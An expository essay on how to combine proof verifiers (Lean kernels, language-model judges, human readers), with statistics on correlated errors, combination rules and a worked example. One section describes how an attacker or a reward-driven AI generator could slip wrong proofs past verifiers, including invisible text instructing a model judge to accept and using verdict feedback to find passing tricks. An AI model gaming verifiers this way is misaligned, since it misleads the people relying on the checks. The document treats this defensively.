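Nobody has to copy anyone for failures to coincide, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved. Applied to verifiers, their argument starts with a large population of verifiers of one kind. For each wrong proof x, let θ(x) be the share of this population that would accept it. If we choose two verifiers at random, the probability that both accept that particular x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the wrong proofs gives

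P(both accept) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average and Var the variance. The last step is the definition of variance. Independence would give only (E[θ])², so the variance is exactly the amount by which joint failures exceed the independent figure. It is zero only if all wrong proofs are equally likely to fool a verifier, apart from a set with probability zero.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90 per cent of wrong proofs with probability 0.01 and the other 10 per cent, which have subtler errors, with probability 0.4. Its average false acceptance rate is

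0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049.

Under independence, two such verifiers would both accept a wrong proof with probability 0.049², or about 0.0024. The actual probability is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.4² ≈ 0.0161,

nearly seven times as high. Once the first verifier has accepted a wrong proof, there is an 82 per cent chance that the proof is one of the subtle ones. The second verifier's chance of accepting it is then about 33 per cent instead of 4.9.

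A majority vote among three of these verifiers would accept about 3.5 per cent of the wrong proofs, compared with 4.9 per cent for a single verifier. If the verifiers' errors were independent, the vote would accept only 0.7 per cent.

Kempe's subtle error in his attempted proof of the four-colour theorem illustrates the same effect. When one careful reader missed it, that was a reason to expect that the next one would too.

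### Language models often share their errors

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of students. Combining five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages produced 69 programs. The 48 that passed an initial 200 tests were then run on a million more. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

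The same few bugs turned up in programs written in different languages and by different agents. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who had used the same specification, thought none of the shared faults in their experiment came from ambiguity.

Voting helped here too, reducing the average number of failures per million from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Of the possible groups, 68 per cent never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average for groups of three would have been below one.

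Language-model judges also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right about 91 per cent of the time.

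Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, the effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Here r was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this equivalent number above 1/r, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

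Kohli also tested whether the models failed together because some items were hard, using disagreement among the 100 people as the measure of difficulty. This measure explained only about 7 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the models erred independently. The result does not contradict Eckhardt and Lee, because their θ depends on what the verifiers themselves find hard. But it suggests that models often fail together on items that people find easy, so a human reviewer might catch errors that a whole panel of models misses.

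In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but the other models often outvoted it.

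Models from different companies can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. They also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so replacing a weak panel with a stronger one may reduce mistakes without making the remaining ones more independent.

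Models' errors also overlap outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

None of these studies used mathematical proofs, so their percentages may not apply to them. In the nearest evidence from mathematics, Mahdavi and colleagues could not remove GPT-5's false acceptances by taking the majority of five verdicts. But those verdicts all came from one model, and they are likely to agree more often than verdicts from different models.

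### Methods that find different things hard

Two different methods can do better than independence. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model by giving each method its own difficulty function. If these functions are θ₁ and θ₂, the joint failure rate is

E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. It is negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly, and joint failures are then rarer than they would be if the methods failed independently.

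Change the earlier example so that each method has trouble with a different 10 per cent of the wrong proofs. Each still accepts its hard proofs with probability 0.4 and all others with probability 0.01, so its own false acceptance rate remains 0.049. The joint rate becomes

0.1 × 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.01² = 0.00088.

This is about a third of the figure expected under independence and one-eighteenth of the figure when both methods had trouble with the same proofs. A negative covariance may be too much to expect, but *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that even without one, Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case. Two equally effective methods used together therefore do at least as well as either one used twice.

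*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analyses real data of this kind from an experiment on railway signalling software. In the experiment, 27 computer science students looked for faults by reading code and 36 by running tests. The students worked on two programs, each with eight planted faults. The next table gives the average share of faults missed.

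| Method | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One of each, calculated fault by fault | 19.9% | 17.9% |

For both programs, a code reader and a tester together missed fewer faults than two people using the same method. For Program 2, they also missed fewer than they would have if their misses were independent, because readers and testers tended to miss different faults. For example, 94 per cent of testers but only 15 per cent of code readers missed one fault, while 81 per cent of code readers and 28 per cent of testers missed another.

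The joint figures come from multiplying the two groups' miss rates for each fault and averaging the results, not from observing actual pairs. This calculation assumes that the two people in a pair miss any particular fault independently of each other. With only eight faults per program, a few unusual ones could also account for the difference between the programs.

No known study measures how often the different kinds of verifier in the first table make the same mistakes, for instance by giving the same wrong proofs to a proof assistant, a language model and human reviewers. Such a comparison would be difficult because a proof assistant cannot read prose, and translating an invalid proof into Lean may repair it. A low joint error rate would also be very hard to measure. If two verifiers each accept one wrong proof in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both should accept the same wrong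 proof about once in a million. To be 99 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher, researchers would have to submit about 4.6 million wrong proofs and find none that both verifiers accept. Butler and Finelli likewise argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions of the same program fail independently at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

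A narrower comparison suggests that two types of automated judge can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 items that a decision model, an alternative to a language-model judge, had confidently judged wrong. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. The sample contained only confident errors, so the overlap may be smaller for less confident ones.

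### When an attacker chooses the input

All these calculations average over inputs that arrive by chance. But an attacker chooses the input, and an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted can in effect do the same. The average joint error rate then matters much less than whether any wrong proof exists that every verifier accepts.

The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture combined bug #14576 in Lean's kernel with an unrelated bug in nanoda. An honest mistake would be very unlikely to trigger both. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that the kernel bug made such combinations possible, because the part of a proof that the kernel skipped could contain whatever would trigger a bug in another checker.

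A bug in each of two kernels is not always enough to get a false proof past both. For example, one kernel might accept a false rule about division, and another might accept a false rule about lists. A proof that uses both rules fails in both kernels, because each kernel rejects one of them. The Collatz proof passed both kernels because the official kernel skipped the part that nanoda should have rejected.

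Someone could also write a prose proof that fools different verifiers in different ways. They could hide an invalid step in 80 pages of routine estimates, where a tired human reviewer would probably miss it, and add invisible text instructing a language model to accept the proof. The reviewer and the model would then miss the same step for unrelated reasons, and their error rates on ordinary papers would not reveal this risk.

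Feedback can make it much easier for a generator to find wrong proofs that two verifiers both accept. Suppose each verifier independently accepts one in 1,000 of the generator's wrong proofs. Without feedback, the generator needs a million attempts on average to get one past both. If it receives each verdict separately, it can first find a trick that works on one verifier, which takes about 1,000 attempts, and then keep that trick while it searches for one that works on the other. This takes about 2,000 attempts in total if the second trick doesn't stop the first from working.

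An attack that needs a separate bug in each verifier fails once developers fix either bug, which is why an up-to-date version of nanoda was enough to stop the Collatz proof.

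## How should verifiers be combined?

When several verifiers examine one claim, somebody must decide how their verdicts add up. There are four main arrangements:

- Every verifier must accept.
- One acceptance is enough.
- Someone splits the claim into parts and sends each part to the method suited to it, and every part must pass.
- Agreement between the verifiers settles the matter, and a person investigates any disagreement.

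### What each rule does to the error rates

Suppose verifier A accepts 5 per cent of wrong claims and rejects 10 per cent of right ones, verifier B accepts 2 per cent of wrong claims and rejects 20 per cent of right ones, and their errors are independent. If both must accept a claim, the pair accepts 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 per cent, of wrong claims and rejects 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent, of right ones. If one acceptance is enough, the pair accepts 6.9 per cent of wrong claims and rejects 2 per cent of right ones.

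Investigating the claims on which A and B disagree gives error rates between those of requiring both to accept a claim and requiring only one to accept it. A and B disagree on 6.8 per cent of wrong claims and 26 per cent of right ones. If the investigator misjudges one disputed claim in 20, the false acceptance rate is 0.44 per cent and the false rejection rate is 3.3 per cent.

These figures assume that both verifiers examined the intended claim. Suppose that for 1 per cent of wrong claims, the encoder gives both verifiers the same wrong statement, which happens to be true, and both accept it. When both must accept, the false acceptance rate is then

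0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1 per cent,

about 11 times as high as before.

| Rule | False acceptance | False acceptance with a 1% chance of a wrong shared statement | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must accept | 0.1% | 1.1% | 28% |
| One acceptance is enough | 6.9% | 7.8% | 2% |
| A person settles disagreements | 0.44% | 1.4% | 3.3% |

Once two different methods have accepted a proof, checking the formal statement again may help more than checking the proof a third time. If a verifier as good as A must also accept the proof, the total stays at about 1.0 per cent and false rejections rise to 35 per cent. If a reader instead compares the formal statement with the original claim and catches four in five of the wrong statements, the total falls to about 0.3 per cent.

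The model that wrote the formal statement is a poor choice to check it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites Tsui (2025), who found that 14 open models missed 64.5 per cent of their own errors on average but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. If that rate applied to formal statements, a self-check would lower the total only to about 0.7 per cent.

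*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) turns the first rule into a running score for a person who questions a language model. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q, where q is an upper bound on the chance that the check passes a false claim. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ, which limits the chance of accepting a false claim to at most δ. For example, two passed checks with q equal to 5 and 2 per cent multiply the score by 20 and 50, for a total of 1,000, which is enough to accept the claim with δ set to 0.1 per cent.

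The bound q must allow for the person's mistakes in carrying out the check. It must also hold for claims that have passed the earlier checks, which are harder to check. In the example with the shared statement, 17 per cent of the wrong claims that pass A have the wrong statement. B accepts about 18 per cent of the wrong claims that reach it, so its factor is about 5, not 50.

Accepting a result when any one verifier accepts it makes sense if each acceptance is nearly conclusive and the verifiers often time out. For example, a user can run three SMT solvers on one query and keep the first certificate produced, because it still has to pass a checker. The rule is dangerous with language-model graders, since a generator only has to get past the weakest grader. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases raised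 the average false acceptance rate to 80.6 per cent for Llama-3-70B and 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o. A panel that contains both and needs only one acceptance would falsely accept at least as often as Llama alone.

Requiring every verifier to accept a proof can reject too many correct proofs when the verifiers are very strict. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes prompts tuned to find errors, some of which made a model reject up to 37.3 per cent of correct proofs. If two prompts that strict made independent errors, requiring both to accept would reject 61 per cent of correct proofs. The researchers had to run a second search for a set of prompts that still caught errors but rejected fewer correct proofs.

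### What a disagreement means

A claim that one verifier accepts and another rejects may still be right. With verifiers A and B above, 79 per cent of disputed claims are right if half of all claims are right, but only 30 per cent are if a tenth of all claims are right. In the research that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, most samples on which verifiers disagreed were wrong, which suggests that the graders accepted too many samples.

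*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) gives a small example of settling disagreements between verifiers by hand. Its system combines a check of the final answer with a check of whether the reasoning justifies that answer. The combined checks agreed with GPT-5.4, a strong separate judge, much better than either check did alone. The researchers read the 17 samples on which the system and GPT-5.4 still disagreed. GPT-5.4 was right on 13 and the system on four, so always siding with GPT-5.4 would have produced four errors. Ten of the system's 13 errors were false acceptances.

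The investigator can also be wrong. Koren notes that a model used as a verifier raises false alarms about conventions or asks for unnecessary generality, and that a person sorting these from real errors may misjudge some. If the author and the verifier both accept the same flawed lemma, they agree and no investigation starts.

### Three tools on every claim

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, describe a system that sends every claim to three tools: the Wolfram Language for symbolic algebra, MATLAB for symbolic and numerical calculation, and Lean with Mathlib. An AI agent, Claude, operates all three.

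The agent first copies the claims word for word into a list and freezes it, so that it cannot later replace a claim with an easier one. It then writes each tool's version of a claim directly from this list, because translating the Wolfram code into Lean would copy any misreading. Ten published rules settle common ambiguities, such as whether the natural numbers include 0. If one reading of a claim could be true and another false, the system checks both.

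The system records the kind of evidence each tool produced rather than taking a vote. There are four kinds: a general proof, an exact certificate, a symbolic check of one instance, and a numerical result within a stated tolerance. The system may report a claim as "proved" only if it has evidence of one of the first two kinds, and as "refuted" only if a tool found a counterexample or proved the negation.

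On 21 October 2026, Eigner and colleagues ran the system on two short claims: that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n, and that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The system split the second claim because 0.37 could be exact or rounded.

| Claim | Wolfram Language | MATLAB | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 divides n³ − n | Proved | Proved, with one step outside the tool | Proved |
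| The maximum is exactly 0.37 | Refuted | Inconclusive | Refuted |
| The maximum rounds to 0.37 | Proved | Inconclusive | Proved |

The maximum of xe⁻ˣ is 1/e ≈ 0.3679. Lean's proof starts from the inequality t + 1 ≤ eᵗ. Setting t = x − 1 gives x ≤ eˣ⁻¹, so xe⁻ˣ ≤ 1/e. MATLAB found the critical point x = 1 and the value there, but it could not prove that no other x gives a larger value.

When MATLAB failed to decide the general statement of the first claim directly, the code wrote n as 6k + r and checked all six remainders r. These cases cover every n, but the code stated this only in a comment. The agent noticed the gap when it back-translated the code.

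The rounded claim is true, but MATLAB's check of it was inconclusive, so a rule requiring every tool to accept a claim would have discarded it. Grading the evidence avoids this, since an inconclusive result does not count against a proof.

The framework also includes an audit that compares each formal version with the original claim. One of its tests changes a single hypothesis and runs the check again. For the cubic, the auditor could replace x ≥ −1 with x ≥ −2, which makes the claim false because p(−2) = −9. If the check still passes, it never used the condition. A person decides what the claims are, which readings the author meant, what to do about each mismatch and whether to accept the final verdicts. Eigner and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on claims with split readings, disagreements or imperfect back-translations.

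The three tools needed about a minute and a half in total, but two claims are too few to measure how many errors the system catches. The researchers did not run the audit on either claim. The larger weakness is that one AI writes all three versions of each claim. If it misreads the claim the same way each time, the claim will appear free of errors and get little human attention. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that another model or a person repeat the audit on a sample.

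### Lean for the logic, Arb for the numbers

Splitting a claim into parts allows each part to be checked by the verifier best suited to it, but no other verifier then checks that part. If one part is wrong and its verifier accepts it, the whole claim passes. The parts also have to fit together. If a proof has three joins between parts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a mismatch, the chance of at least one mismatch is about 3 per cent.

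Li, Saha and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind in *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* and applied it to Grothendieck's constant, which limits how far the optimum of a certain discrete problem can fall below that of its continuous relaxation. In 1977 Jean-Louis Krivine proved that the constant is at most about 1.78221. A 2011 proof showed that it is strictly smaller than Krivine's bound but gave no number. AI agents tightened individual steps of that proof and lowered Krivine's bound by 10⁻¹⁷. Other work has since lowered the bound to 1.7799.

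The method is easiest to see in the researchers' warm-up example. Let Pₙ be half the perimeter of a regular polygon with 2ⁿ⁺² sides inside a circle of radius 1. If sin x > x − x³/c for the relevant x and π < 4, then

π − Pₙ < (4/c)/4ⁿ.

When an agent replaces c = 4 with c = 6, the constant 4/c falls from 1 to 2/3. The rest of the proof keeps its structure, and Lean rechecks it with the new number.

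Harder estimates need more arithmetic than Lean can do efficiently, so these bounds enter the Lean file as axioms, and an evaluator recomputes them with Arb, an interval arithmetic library. For example, one axiom stated that a quotient of derivatives is at most 2 in absolute value throughout a rectangle, and it passed because the Arb program returned an upper bound of about 1.5519. When the team restarted the search five times, the evaluator rejected six of 34 candidates, all six because no interval calculation supported their numerical claims.

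At this join, a user has to trust three things:

- The program computes the function that the axiom names, with the same parameters and over the same domain.
- Arb encloses that function correctly, and the program rounds the result in the safe direction.
- The evaluator's register pairs each axiom with the right program.

Lean checks none of these.

The first assumption failed because the programs evaluated the function with an infinite series but added only a fixed number of terms, with no rigorous bound on the rest. Arb correctly enclosed the finite sum, but Lean correctly derived the consequences of a claim about the full function. A note in the source code described the treatment of the missing terms as heuristic. By the time the problem was discovered on 3 May 2026, the evaluator had accepted a value of 1/268,000 for the key constant in the proof, where smaller is better. After a human-directed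 audit replaced the series with an integral, the system certified 1/3 and later 2/7, which is more than 76,000 times the value it had accepted before. The published improvement of 10⁻¹⁷ uses 2/7.

The evaluator now searches the code for the names of the faulty routines and compares each declared value with the audited one. This prevents the same error from recurring. But the agent that edits the proof may still write a new numerical program and the axiom that relies on it, and a person compares the two only afterwards. The agents' instructions describe this as nearly risk-free because such axioms can only state numerical bounds. That seems too optimistic, because a single false bound can make the axioms contradictory.

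The list of axioms at least shows where the Lean proof relies on outside results. The final version of the key lemma depends on 16 axioms: Lean's three standard ones, nine facts taken from the 2011 argument, one about where certain values lie, and three numerical bounds. The team did not keep two data files that the programs for these bounds read, so anyone repeating the numerical check has to regenerate them first.

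### When step-by-step checking pays

Extra checks also take computing time. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* for Theoria, the system that rewrites a solution as small steps and either certifies it or declines to. They used freely downloadable models on 100 graduate-level science questions (GPQA), the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME competition and 100 easier mathematics problems (MATH-500), and ran each set three times. The table shows their strongest configuration. Coverage is the share of attempts that Theoria certified.

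| Problems | Right without checking | Coverage | Right among certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% |
| AIME | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| MATH-500 | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% |

Gupta and colleagues do not set a penalty for wrong answers, but we can calculate from their figures how large it must be for certification to be better than giving every answer. Our calculation scores a right answer as 1, a declined one as 0 and a wrong one as −c, and ignores compute. On GPQA, giving every answer scores an average of 0.563 − 0.437c per question and giving only certified answers scores 0.307 − 0.043c, so certification is better once c exceeds about 0.65. The threshold is about 0.58 on AIME but about 5.7 on MATH-500, because most of the answers the system discards there are right.

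Theoria produced about 45,000 tokens (fragments of words) per GPQA question, compared with about 5,300 for a single answer. A model could answer the question eight times with that many tokens. When an answer was accepted only if all eight attempts agreed, 35 of the 100 questions had an accepted answer, and 29 of those answers were right (82.9 per cent). Theoria's accuracy at the same coverage was 87.6 per cent, which is 4.8 points higher, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so the study does not show which method is better. With 30 attempts, which used 1.57 times as many tokens in total as Theoria, voting selected 41 questions and got 38 right.

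Voting needs short answers that a program can compare, so it does not work for proofs. For a theorem, the user needs the checked chain of steps itself, and its quality is uncertain. Stronger models audited the 105 certified GPQA chains without the answer key. Depending on how their verdicts were combined, 61.0 to 67.6 per cent of the chains passed, although 87.6 per cent had the right answer. No person judged the chains, so some of the auditors' objections may have been mistaken.

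Many of Theoria's refusals also had nothing to do with the mathematics. In a separate run of 100 problems, the system completed 88, and in 52 of those no judge saw a proof because the system had failed to write the argument in the required form. A combination rule should treat such a result as inconclusive, because a rule that counts it as a rejection can reject a correct proof over a formatting failure.

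This evidence suggests that step-by-step checking is worth trying on hard problems where a wrong answer would have serious consequences and voting is impossible, but that it is a poor use of tokens where the model is nearly always right.

### A worked procedure

Suppose an AI-written paper contains a theorem about the cubic p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1:

p(n) ≤ 0.825·eⁿ for every positive integer n.

The proof has a numerical constant, separate checks for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a general argument that eⁿ grows faster than p(n) from there on.

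A mathematician who takes responsibility for the result settles the exact statement before any tool runs. They specify that n starts at 1, that the arithmetic is over the real numbers and that 0.825 is exact. They then write the Lean statement, or read every part of it if an AI wrote it. A second person translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical language. As a test, they also let n start at 0, which should make the theorem false because p(0) = 1 is greater than 0.825.

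Next they divide the proof into parts:

| Part | What has to be true | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | e > 2.718 | Interval arithmetic |
| Cases | p(n) ≤ 0.825 × 2.718ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3, 4 | Exact arithmetic |
| Argument | p(n + 1) ≤ (32/15)·p(n) for n ≥ 4 | Human reader and Lean |
| Whole theorem | The inequality for every n ≥ 1 | Lean |

Checking the cases comes first because it takes the least work. The values of p are 0, 3, 16 and 45, and the right-hand sides are about 2.24, 6.09, 16.57 and 45.02, so all four pass.

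The general argument uses the factorisation p(n) = (n − 1)²(n + 1), which gives

p(n + 1)/p(n) = (n/(n − 1))² × (n + 2)/(n + 1).

Both factors shrink as n grows, so for n ≥ 4 the ratio is at most its value at n = 4, which is 32/15, or about 2.13. Each further step multiplies p by at most 32/15 and eⁿ by about 2.718, so the inequality still holds. A language model can search this argument for gaps before a person reads it. The reader checks the model's objections but gives its approval no weight. Making the bound 32/15 a separate lemma in the Lean file connects the formal proof to the written one.

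The mathematician then checks each join. The cases need a lower bound for e, so the mathematician confirms that 2.718 is less than e. The bound must also be close enough to e, since 2.717 would leave the case n = 4 inconclusive. The cases must reach n = 4 because the general argument fails from n = 3 to n = 4, where the ratio is 45/16, or about 2.81. Proving the whole theorem in Lean would check this last join, since Lean rejects an induction that starts at 4 without a proof for n = 4.

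Passing results from the interval program to Lean needs the most care. Mathlib already contains a proof that e > 2.7182818283, so Lean needs no numerical axiom here. For a harder constant, someone has to compare the axiom with the program line by line to check that both use the same function, domain, parameters and direction of inequality. They can also recompute the value from a different formula, or add more terms to a series. If the new range does not overlap the old one, at least one of them does not contain the function's true value. This test might have exposed the truncated series in the work on Grothendieck's constant.

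The final report lists each part with its exact statement, the tool and version, the kind of evidence, the remaining assumptions and the person who approved it. For this theorem, it could state that Lean checked a proof of the whole result from its three standard axioms, that an exact program confirmed the four cases, and that one named mathematician read the general argument. The report should also list anything left unchecked or inconclusive, and it should not merge the entries into a single score.

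Suppose the paper had printed 0.824 instead. A language-model grader accepts the proof, but the check of n = 4 fails. The mathematician investigates the disagreement rather than counting votes, first confirming that both verifiers examined the same statement and then finding the smallest calculation that shows the dispute. Here p(4) = 45, while 0.824·e⁴ is about 44.989, so the theorem is false as printed. The smallest constant that works is 45/e⁴ ≈ 0.82420, which the author rounded down, although a constant in an upper bound must be rounded up. The mathematician approves 0.825 as a new version of the statement, keeps the old version on record and reruns every check that uses the constant.

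The conflict would be harder to resolve if Lean accepted the version with 0.824. The mathematician would then compare the Lean statement with the claim, print the list of axioms and check the proof with a second kernel, in that order, because a wrong statement or an extra axiom is quicker to find than a kernel bug. If none of these checks explains the conflict, the verdict on the theorem remains inconclusive.
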